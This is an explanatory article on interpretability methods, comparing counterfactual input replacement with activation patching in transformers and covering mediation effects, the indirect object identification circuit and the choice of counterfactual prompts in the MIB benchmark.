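# Counterfactual input replacement and activation patching: how to check that an intervention on a neural network acted on its target

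## Two ways to intervene on a neural network

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can inspect every number in its computation, but this rarely shows which part of the computation produces a given behaviour. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, therefore run experiments in which they change something, run the network again and compare the outputs. One method, counterfactual input replacement, changes the input text and lets the network run as usual. The other, activation patching, keeps the text and overwrites some of the intermediate values partway through the computation.

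Both methods test claims such as "the model chose this pronoun because the subject of the sentence is female". With either method, an experimenter can make the change exactly as planned and still either leave the property the claim is about unchanged or change much else along with it.

### From tokens to logits

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind nearly all recent language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, each vector has 768 numbers. The transformer combines each token's vector with information about the token's position. The resulting vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps at every token position. A stack of layers then updates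 the stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of these computes a vector from the current stream and changes the stream only by adding that vector to it.

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP processes each position separately. An attention block consists of several heads running in parallel. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Millière and Buckner) explains that each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is scaled and normalised to give a weight, and the head's output at a position is the weighted sum of the value vectors. In GPT-style models, this sum includes only the value vectors from that position and earlier ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. "Activation" means any of these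 intermediate values, from a single number (a neuron) to the whole residual stream at one position.

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival. If "he" has a logit of 14 and "she" a logit of 11, the difference is 3. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, "he" is then e³, or about 20, times as probable as "she". Raising both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure excludes the effect of parts of the network that only make pronouns in general more likely.

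### One prompt pair, three runs

"He" is a natural next word after the prompt "The king from Paris said that". A counterfactual input is "The queen from Paris said that", which differs in one word and, the experimenter hopes, in only one property, the gender of the subject. Gender is the target variable.

Activation patching also requires a site, specified by a layer, a token position and a component. In this example, the site is the residual stream at the second token, after layer 6 of 12. The experimenter first runs the model on the "queen" prompt, which is the donor run, and saves the vector at that site. The experimenter then runs the model on the "king" prompt, replaces the vector at the site with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

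| | Original run | Input-replaced run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "The king from Paris said that" | "The queen from Paris said that" | "The king from Paris said that" |
| Layers 1 to 6 | computed from "king" | computed from "queen" | computed from "king" |
| The site (second token, after layer 6) | "king" vector | "queen" vector | "queen" vector, copied in |
| Other positions, after layer 6 | may carry information from "king" | may carry information from "queen" | may carry information from "king" |
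| Layers 7 to 12 | computed from a "king" state | computed from a "queen" state | computed from a mixture |

The weights are the same in all three runs, and so are the activations at "The", which precedes the word that differs. In the patched run, the experimenter sets the value at one site, and the network computes the values at the sites downstream. This point is central to the analysis in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026). According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the patched run's output usually falls between those of the two unpatched runs.

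The last two rows of the table show the main difference between the methods. By the end of layer 6, attention heads may already have copied something about "king" to the positions of "said" and "that", and the patch leaves those copies in place. If the experimenter instead overwrote the stream at every position after layer 6, the later layers would receive no trace of "king", and the output would exactly match that of the input-replaced run. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason few studies intervene on full layers. A patch is therefore useful when it replaces only some of the activations, such as those at one position, head, neuron or subspace (a set of directions in the space of activations). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats the other cases as special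 forms of the subspace patch.

Noising copies counterfactual activations into the original run, such as "queen" activations into the "king" run. Denoising copies original activations into the counterfactual run, such as "king" activations into the "queen" run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two estimate different causal quantities, so a report of a patching result has to state the direction. Writers have also called activation patching "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation", though some use each of these terms for something narrower.

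The example also assumes that "king" and "queen" are one token each, so the second position in one prompt corresponds to the second position in the other. Longer edits break this alignment. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports patches between prompts of different lengths and identifies the sites by their position in the model's response.

### Other values to put at the site

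An experimenter can overwrite a site without any matched donor prompt. Four common edits are:

- **Zero:** set the activation to 0.
- **Mean:** set it to its average over some collection of texts.
- **Resample:** set it to the value it took on another input drawn at random.
- **Mean-difference:** add to it the average activation on inputs with one value of the target variable ("queen" prompts, say) minus the average on inputs with the other.

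These edits test different things. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, and Mueller and colleagues point out that a neuron's ordinary resting value may be far from zero. Zeroing the stream at "king" would remove gender, but also the information that the word is a singular noun and names a monarch. The survey describes such constant edits as high in recall and low in precision. In a test of subject–verb agreement, for instance, ablating (disabling) a neuron that detects the word "dog" might lower the probability of "is" relative to "are", even though the neuron does not track grammatical number in general. A donor prompt that differs only in number ("The keys" for "The key") gives a more precise test, but it misses components that do not respond to that contrast.

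Usage of the term "counterfactual" also varies. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies it to any activation that a component would not produce on the given input without intervention, including zeros and means. The term "counterfactual input" is narrower and refers to a real text that the network processes from the first layer to the last.

### The indirect object identification task

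Many patching experiments use indirect object identification (IOI) as a test case. The model receives "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the repeated subject. The outcome measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together produce a behaviour. In outline, Duplicate Token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-Inhibition heads use that signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also contains Backup Name Movers, which show little effect until an experimenter disables the Name Movers. Researchers refer to heads by layer and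 number, counting from zero, so L9H9, a Name Mover, is head 9 of layer 9.

Two counterfactual inputs are common. One swaps the roles so that Mary gives the milk, which makes "John" the right answer and should change the sign of the logit difference. The other, which papers label ABC, uses three different names, as in "Alice and Bob … Charlie". Because no name repeats, the prompt is no longer an instance of the task. Kadu and colleagues note that this circuit became a reference for judging automated circuit-finding methods, and that the task is now part of an interpretability benchmark.

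### From mediation analysis to causal abstraction

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups forced individual neurons on or off in word embeddings, translation models and image generators, as Mueller and colleagues recount. The approach became systematic in 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, to score how much single neurons and attention heads contributed to a language model's gender bias. Their paired prompts differed in one pronoun, "she" or "he". In the same year, Atticus Geiger and co-workers began a series of papers on whether a simple high-level model can stand in for a network, so that the effects of the model's parts summarise the effects of parts of the network. The Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists these papers. Kevin Meng and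 colleagues used patching to locate stored facts in 2022, the IOI circuit followed, and Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in 2023. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory that treats patching, ablation, mediation analysis and steering with added vectors as operations on causal models.

### What an ideal intervention requires

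Philosophers and statisticians had by then spent decades on a more basic problem: what must a manipulation of X be like, if a change in Y afterwards is to show that X causes Y? The common answer is that it must be "surgical". Any change in Y has to come about through X and in no other way. In Judea Pearl's formalism the operation do(X = x) deletes the equation that normally determines X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves every other equation alone. James Woodward's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, consists of four conditions on the intervention:

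- It alone determines the value of X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves unchanged all other causes of Y, apart from those on the path that runs from the intervention through X to Y.

A placebo effect breaks the second condition because patients recover from being given a pill, not from the drug in it. An experimenter who checks the weather before setting a barometer's needle breaks the third because the needle's position will still predict storms without causing them.

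Statisticians guard against the barometer problem by randomising. In a drug trial, a coin toss assigns the treatment, so a patient's age, for example, cannot influence both who gets the drug and who recovers. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines call this a structural intervention, which acts directly on only one variable, X, and cuts it off from its other causes. A parametric intervention shifts X but leaves its other causes at work, as when a study adds $10,000 a year to people's existing incomes. A patch at a site resembles a structural intervention, and a mean-difference edit resembles a parametric one. *Interventions and Causal Inference* also mentions "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables in a correlated way, so that a change in Y could be due to either.

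By these standards, a neural network seems ideal for experiments. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes it as a deterministic causal model, in which the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. The same prompt can therefore serve as its own control, without random assignment. If X is simply the vector at the site, a patch satisfies all four of Woodward's conditions.

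But the claim under test concerns gender, a higher-level property that the vector encodes, perhaps together with vectors elsewhere. Philosophers who study mechanisms describe a similar relation between wholes and parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter explain in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that a whole's behaviour cannot change without some change in its parts, but the parts can change without affecting that behaviour. If gender relates to activations as a whole relates to its parts, an experimenter can change the encoded gender only by changing activations, and can easily change activations without affecting it.

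When X is gender, the vector from the "queen" run also carries every other difference between the two runs at that site, such as the identity of the word and its associations with chess, bees and a rock band. Some of these may affect the pronoun without going through gender, which would make the patch fat-handed. Patching a smaller site may not fix this, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The patch also may not set the subject's gender throughout the network, because the copies at "said" and "that" still come from "king". The later layers then receive a combination that perhaps no ordinary sentence would produce.

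Replacing the input avoids that mixture, since every activation in the run comes from one coherent text. But the intervention is still fat-handed, because changing the word also changes everything the network computes from it. A network that had only learned that "she" tends to follow "queen" would pass the test just as well as one with a general representation of gender. Replacing the input also fails the first condition. The experimenter sets the text, and the network still computes gender from it in the usual way, if it does so at all.

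A careful edit can reduce these side effects without removing them. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) describes an algorithm that changes the grammatical gender of a noun in a real sentence, using the sentence's syntactic structure to build the counterfactual. One of its Spanish examples is about a woman who gave birth to six babies. The counterfactual is still meaningful but very unlikely, so the edit changes plausibility as well as gender. This partly helps the study because it breaks the usual correlation between grammatical gender and meaning. But an experimenter who sees only the model's output cannot tell whether the model responded to the change in gender or in plausibility.

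An experiment that fails Woodward's conditions can still be useful. The philosophical paper *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* proposes a less strict standard. Under this standard, an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined under a conceivable ideal intervention and the actual intervention can, all things considered, reliably identify that effect. In the king and queen example, the experimenter would need separate evidence that the represented gender changed and that the other differences between the two words did not cause the change in the pronoun.

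## What each intervention measures

Even if an edit changes only the intended property, input replacement and patching will usually give different numbers, because each compares a different pair of runs. Mediation analysis has names for these numbers and equations that relate them.

### The total effect of a new input

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave a GPT-2 model the prompt "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1. They report the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, as the total effect. The natural logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference, which rises from about −2.0 to about 2.6, so the total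 effect in logits is about 4.5.

Input replacement always measures a total effect, because the output reflects every component that responds to the changed word. The figure of 4.5 would be the same whether one attention head caused the whole change or a hundred heads contributed to it.

### Four runs and five effects

An experimenter needs two more runs to isolate one component's contribution. Let a be the original input, a′ the counterfactual input, and Y the outcome, such as the logit difference. Let M be the component under study, such as an attention head, and M(a) its output on the original input.

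| Outcome | Input text | Output of M | Type of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | original | computed from the original | original run |
| Y(a′) | counterfactual | computed from the counterfactual | input-replaced run |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | original | copied from the counterfactual run | noising |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | counterfactual | copied from the original run | denoising |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues define five quantities from these outcomes:

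- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- Interaction: INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is how much the outcome falls when only the mediator M takes its counterfactual value. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is how much the outcome rises when only M takes its original value. The pure direct effect (PDE) is how much the outcome rises when everything except M responds to the original text.

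The first two terms of INT are the NIE, and the last two are the PIE with its sign reversed. Hence INT = NIE − PIE, or

NIE = PIE + INT.

Adding the NIE and the PDE cancels Y(a, M(a′)) and leaves Y(a) − Y(a′), the total effect. Substituting PIE + INT for the NIE gives

TE = PIE + PDE + INT.

INT therefore measures how much more or less M matters when the rest of the network is processing the original text. Noising includes this dependence in M's score, while denoising leaves it out.

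These definitions go back to Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), which discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the natural indirect effect, one would withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. No ordinary trial can do this, because it requires knowing how the same patient behaves both with and without the drug. Vig and colleagues point out that an experimenter can run a neural network under both conditions.

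Two papers can both report an "NIE" and mean different things. Pearl starts from the reference condition, without the drug, and changes the intermediate variable. If a′ is the reference, Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. The choice of original prompt also matters, because exchanging a and a′ turns the NIE into minus the PIE, although it leaves INT unchanged. With "king" and "queen", either prompt could equally be called the original, so a clear report names the text that the model read and the text that supplied the activation.

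### AND and OR

Two toy networks show how much the measures can differ. Each contains M and one other component, B, both of which equal 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. The first network outputs 1 only if M and B are both 1, and the second outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The table also includes a third network, which sums M and B.

| Network | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | TE | NIE | PIE | PDE | INT |
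|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| M OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Input replacement gives a total effect of 1 for both AND and OR, so it does not distinguish them. Noising M in the OR network has no effect, because B is still 1. An experimenter who ran only this test might conclude that M plays no part in the behaviour, although M can produce the output by itself. Denoising is misleading in the opposite way for AND, where restoring M alone has no effect even though the network cannot produce the output without it.

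All three networks follow the formula Y = pM + qB + rMB, where the PIE is p, the PDE is q and INT is r. AND has only the product term, with r = 1. OR has p = q = 1 and r = −1, and its negative product term prevents double-counting when M and B are both 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component's original value is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. In both cases, the result depends on the state of the rest of the network. They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". If the counterfactual input is random words, noising any one of the two words, the head or the neuron breaks the completion,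 but denoising restores it only at the neuron.

The neuron's saved value already reflects both words and what the head computed, so copying it in makes the earlier steps unnecessary. A successful denoising patch at a late site may therefore give little evidence of where the network does the computation. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising has to restore only a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising exposes every part the output depends on.

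Trained networks contain structures like these. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small by both noising and denoising the connections between components. They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it by both. As a check on the IOI task, they deleted one or two connections into the same component. Deleting one AND connection did about as much damage as deleting two. Deleting one OR connection did little damage. Deleting two ADDER connections did much more damage than deleting one. Almost all OR connections came from heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable parts, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

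Most automated searches only use noising. If such a search tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those that seem not to matter, it removes one branch of an OR, which makes the other branch essential. The order of the search determines which branch survives. On three tasks, compared with noising-only circuits, the circuits that Chen and colleagues found by using both noising and denoising varied less between random seeds, and removing them hurt the model's performance more, but they were no better at reproducing the model's output. The AND, OR and ADDER labels depend on the two searches returning about equally many connections, since a larger noising circuit would make some ADDER connections look like AND.

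### The residual stream as a bypass

A component M can interact with other parts of the network even without a designated partner like B. Every head and MLP only adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers receive only the sum of M's output and the rest of the stream, which is M's bypass. M's effect can therefore depend on anything in the bypass. If M is a head, the bypass consists of the stream entering the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. If M is an MLP, the bypass is the stream that the MLP reads.

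Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the size of this dependence. Let δM be the change in M's output between the two inputs and δB the change in the bypass. The four runs put the residual stream at the four corners of a parallelogram: a starting point under a′, that point plus δM, plus δB, and plus both. Let Ψ be the function by which the remaining layers turn the stream into the outcome. If Ψ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum, then adding δM changes the outcome by the same amount whether or not δB is present, and INT is zero. Otherwise

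INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB,

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It records how the slope of Ψ in one direction changes as the stream moves in another. The equation leads to an upper bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram).

For example, suppose the stream is a single number and Ψ(z) = z², with a starting point of 0, δM = 1 and δB = 2. The four outcomes are 0, 1, 4 and 9, so INT is 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, and multiplying it by δM and δB also gives 4.

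The interaction must therefore be small if the two inputs produce similar activations at M or in its bypass, or if the later layers are nearly affine between those activations. A small interaction does not show that any of these conditions holds, because a large change can still have a purely additive effect. In the IOI circuit, the three heads in GPT-2 small's last layer have interactions of 0.002 to 0.021 logits. Only one MLP and the final normalisation come after them, so there are few nonlinear steps that could produce an interaction. Two heads in layer 9 have interactions of −1.6 and −2.3 logits.

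INT also depends on the scale of the outcome. If M and its bypass each add 1 to a logit difference that starts at 0, INT is 0 in logits. As probability ratios, the four outcomes are 1, e, e and e², so INT is (e − 1)², or about 3. Vig and colleagues, who used probability ratios, found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and called this surprising for a nonlinear model. Pearl shows that this sum holds in linear models. In general, the total effect is the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change.

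### How often noising and denoising disagree

How much the direction matters depends on the task, the model and the counterfactual. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by NIE and by PIE and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. For subject–verb agreement the correlation was 0.996, so the direction hardly mattered. For IOI in GPT-2 small it was 0.919 when the counterfactual replaced key tokens with similar ones, and 0.509 when the counterfactual was an ABC prompt, in which no name repeats. For IOI in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so a component's rank in one direction barely predicted its rank in the other.

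Tests of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, a tool that converts hand-written programs into transformer weights, found no interaction in 99 of them. Researchers use such networks to validate interpretability methods because they already know the right answer. A method that confuses the NIE with the PIE could pass validation on most of these networks and still fail on a trained model.

The IOI circuit shows which components each direction misses. The values below are in logits, averaged over 1,000 pairs of an original and an ABC prompt, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in brackets. Induction heads help detect the repeated name, and Negative Name Movers favour the wrong name.

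| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

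L9H9 resembles the OR network. Copying its output into an ABC run raises the logit difference more than copying any other head's output does, yet replacing its output in the original run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Noising is even more misleading for L9H6, which has the second-largest PIE. The model does better when this head's output is replaced, so anyone using noising alone would classify it as harmful.

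The S-Inhibition, Induction and Duplicate Token heads resemble the AND network. They carry a signal about which name later heads should avoid. This signal matters a great deal in the original prompt, but restoring it in an ABC prompt does not help the Name Movers, because that prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John".

These averages don't show how much the PIE varies between prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. The intervals around the means are narrow only because there are 1,000 pairs.

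Mean ablation, which Kevin Wang and colleagues used when they found the circuit, gives no PIE or INT, since no single input produces the inserted value. It can also change which heads appear important. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that one-at-a-time mean ablation barely detects L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11, although all three contribute in combination with other heads. L4H11 ranks seventh out of 144 under noising from ABC prompts.

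### Removing the circuit and removing everything

Single-component scores do not, in general, sum to the effect of the whole set, though explanations of circuits often reuse them as if they did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of the individual NIEs plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A set of 26 heads has 67,108,837 such subsets.

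For a pair, this cross-interaction is the change in one component's NIE when the other is already ablated. Its sign is opposite to that of INT. It is −1 in the AND network, where M loses its effect once B is ablated, and +1 in the OR network, where M gains one. The Greater-Than task gives a positive example. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Ablating MLP1 lowers the outcome measure by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517, a sum of 0.891. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum because the two overlap in function, so each matters more when the other is missing.

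Noising all 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Noising all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68, and the effect is smaller than that of noising the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is ablated, because the remaining heads then favour the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52, and 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 gives the total of about 3.68.

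Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing only those in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Researchers often remove a circuit and use the resulting damage to measure how much of the behaviour it produces. Here, part of the damage comes from attention heads whose effects the circuit normally outweighs.

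Patching one site at a time cannot reveal some interactions between sites, however many experiments one runs. Kadu and colleagues consider two heads, one of which feeds the other. Patching the earlier head lets the later one recompute its output, and patching the later head leaves the earlier one at its original value. Neither run combines a changed earlier head with a chosen output at the later head, so both miss any interaction that appears only in that combination. If the connections are idealised as linear and the candidate explanations are cubic polynomials, single-site patching leaves 3 of 10 dimensions undetermined with two sites and 40 of 56 with five.

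Two further runs supply the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues did this for pairs of S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers in the IOI circuit, and found that changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The median of the largest deviation in each set of runs was 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small deviations, but numerical noise made the comparison with unrelated heads inconclusive.

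For these pairs, then, a single-site score carries over well when the Name Mover's output is fixed. That is a large restriction, because S-Inhibition heads are known to work by changing what the Name Movers attend to and therefore what they write. The result is also compatible with L9H9's interaction of −2.281, because that interaction is with L9H9's entire bypass and may depend little on any one S-Inhibition head.

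### Why removing the interaction does not help

Ranking components by PIE instead of NIE might avoid the complication from INT, but in the IOI circuit it finds the Name Movers and misses most of the heads they depend on. Noising ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads (which pass information from each token to the next) in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high, L5H5 at 19th.

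Switching the counterfactual prompt to similar-token replacements nearly eliminates INT and makes the two rankings almost agree, but then even noising leaves all four Induction heads out of the top 26. The choice of counterfactual therefore determines which mechanisms an experiment can find. Treating the whole circuit as one component does not help either, because the circuit still interacts with the heads outside it. An exact account would require testing every combination, which is impractical for any sizeable model.

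Epidemiologists have faced the same problem, and some argue for reporting the interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes "mediated interaction" with the same four terms as INT. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give it a medical meaning. In their simplified example of mediated interaction, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, but the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. In pure mediation, the damage lasts, as when radiation permanently damages the gonads and can cause infertility long after the exposure has ended. A doctor would want to know which applies, since stopping the exposure helps only in the first case.

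Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise propose INT as a diagnostic. An experimenter who has already noised a component can measure it with one more patched run, in the other direction. In the IOI circuit, a positive INT with a PIE near zero marks heads that work only in a particular context. A positive INT with a negative PIE marks the Negative Name Movers. A negative INT, with the NIE below the PIE, occurs in the Name Movers and in most of the backup heads, which can take over in a form of self-repair. Such compensation can hide the contribution of a whole group of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating all three Name Movers together lowers a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28.

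The sign of INT can suggest a mechanism but does not identify it. Three of the backup heads, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have a negative INT, yet ablating the Name Movers changes their effects by at most 0.02, so they are not replacing the Name Movers in this experiment. L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its NIE grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers are ablated. Duplicate Token heads and Negative Name Movers both have a positive INT, but ablating an S-Inhibition head makes Duplicate Token heads less helpful and Negative Name Movers less harmful. Finding these differences requires tests on pairs or groups of heads.

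IOI is also an unusually favourable case for interpreting INT this way. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads by function, partly by ablating them in groups, so the values of INT could be compared with independent labels. Most circuits have no such labels. Where functions are spread across many components, an interaction between two components may also mix several relationships that a single sign can't describe.

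## Choosing a counterfactual input

The choice of counterfactual affects which mechanisms an experiment can find. The usual rule, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that the replacement text should remove the relevant information and leave the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. Two texts that differ in this way form a minimal pair.

### What else changes

Even a one-word edit can change several related facts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Replacing Paris with Rome changes the country and the local language, but not the continent. If a patch from the Rome run makes the model answer "Italy", the patch may have replaced only the model's representation of the country, or its whole representation of the city.

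The same edit can change a prompt's length in tokens for one model but not for another. Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 encode a number such as 27 as one token, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 split it into digits. Replacing 27 with 7 therefore misaligns the two prompts' token positions only in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

The plausibility of a counterfactual input is easier to overlook. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes questions that state an object's colour and then ask for it, such as "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of them correctly. Replacing only the noun, as in a pink banana, lowered its accuracy to 70%, and replacing only the colour, as in yellow salmon, lowered it to 72%. With both replaced, as in a yellow banana, its accuracy was 96%.

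The prompt contained the answer every time, so the score probably dropped because a pink banana contradicts what the model learned in training. Qwen 2.5 0.5B correctly answered all or nearly all of the edited versions of these questions. The test set has only 50 questions, so a gap of a few points means little, but a drop of about 20 points suggests that an edit meant to change one word also created a conflict between the prompt and the model's knowledge.

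### Seven ways to change a sum

MIB's arithmetic task shows how much the choice of counterfactual matters. It pairs "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with seven other prompts. The last column of the table below gives the carry, the 1 that a person adding on paper would carry from the ones place to the tens place.

| What changes | Numbers | Sum | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 27 + 64 | 91 | 1 |
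| Both numbers, at random | 42 + 29 | 71 | 1 |
| Ones digit of the first number | 24 + 64 | 88 | 0 |
| Ones digit of the second number | 27 + 61 | 88 | 0 |
| Tens digit of the first number | 47 + 64 | 111 | 1 |
| Tens digit of the second number | 27 + 44 | 71 | 1 |
| Carry from the ones column | 21 + 60 | 81 | 0 |
| Carry from the tens column | 77 + 64 | 141 | 1 |

All seven change the answer, but they test different things. The random pair in this example happens to keep the carry at 1, so a patch from that run cannot show whether the model represents carrying. Changing one ones digit removes the carry but also changes the last digit of the answer. The pair 21 + 60 removes the carry and keeps the last digit, so it is the closest to a minimal pair for carrying. It still changes the tens digit of the answer, because changing the carry always does this when the tens digits of the two numbers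 stay the same.

Mueller and colleagues got a misleading result when they looked for a representation of the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, because their donors differed from the originals in the tens digit of the answer as well as in the carry. When they patched the residual stream at the last token in the middle layers, the outputs matched what a change in the carry would produce. But copying the tens digit of the donor's answer would have given the same outputs. For example, if the original is 17 + 75 = 92 and the donor is 11 + 71 = 82, removing the carry from the original gives 82, and so does replacing its 9 with the donor's 8.

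The closely matched pairs held so much fixed that the carry and the tens digit always changed together. A less similar donor separates the two explanations. With 17 + 25 = 42 as the original and 30 + 47 = 77 as the donor, removing the carry gives 32, while copying the tens digit gives 72. When Mueller and colleagues used random donors, the patches failed completely. They concluded that the site probably holds the tens digit of the answer, and that the models may have no carry variable or may encode it nonlinearly.

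Combining several counterfactuals can separate such variables. In an IOI prompt that begins "Nick and John" and continues "Nick offered a nail to", the S-Inhibition heads could signal which name repeats or whether the repeated name came first or second. Reversing the opening to "John and Nick" changes only the order. Reversing it and also having John make the offer changes only which name repeats. MIB fits a linear model to the results of patching four S-Inhibition heads from such donors:

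logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name,

where each variable is 1 if the donor matches the original and −1 if it does not. The predicted logit difference is 2.82 without a change, 1.29 if only the name signal changes and −1.19 if only the position signal changes. The position signal is thus strong enough to reverse the answer, while the name signal is not. A donor that changed both would have given −2.73 and left their contributions mixed together.

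### Fixed pairings and comparable scores

MIB assigns a fixed set of counterfactuals to every prompt so that it tests different methods on the same problem. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition built on the benchmark, kept these pairings. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods, some to find circuits and others to find the directions that encode a given variable.

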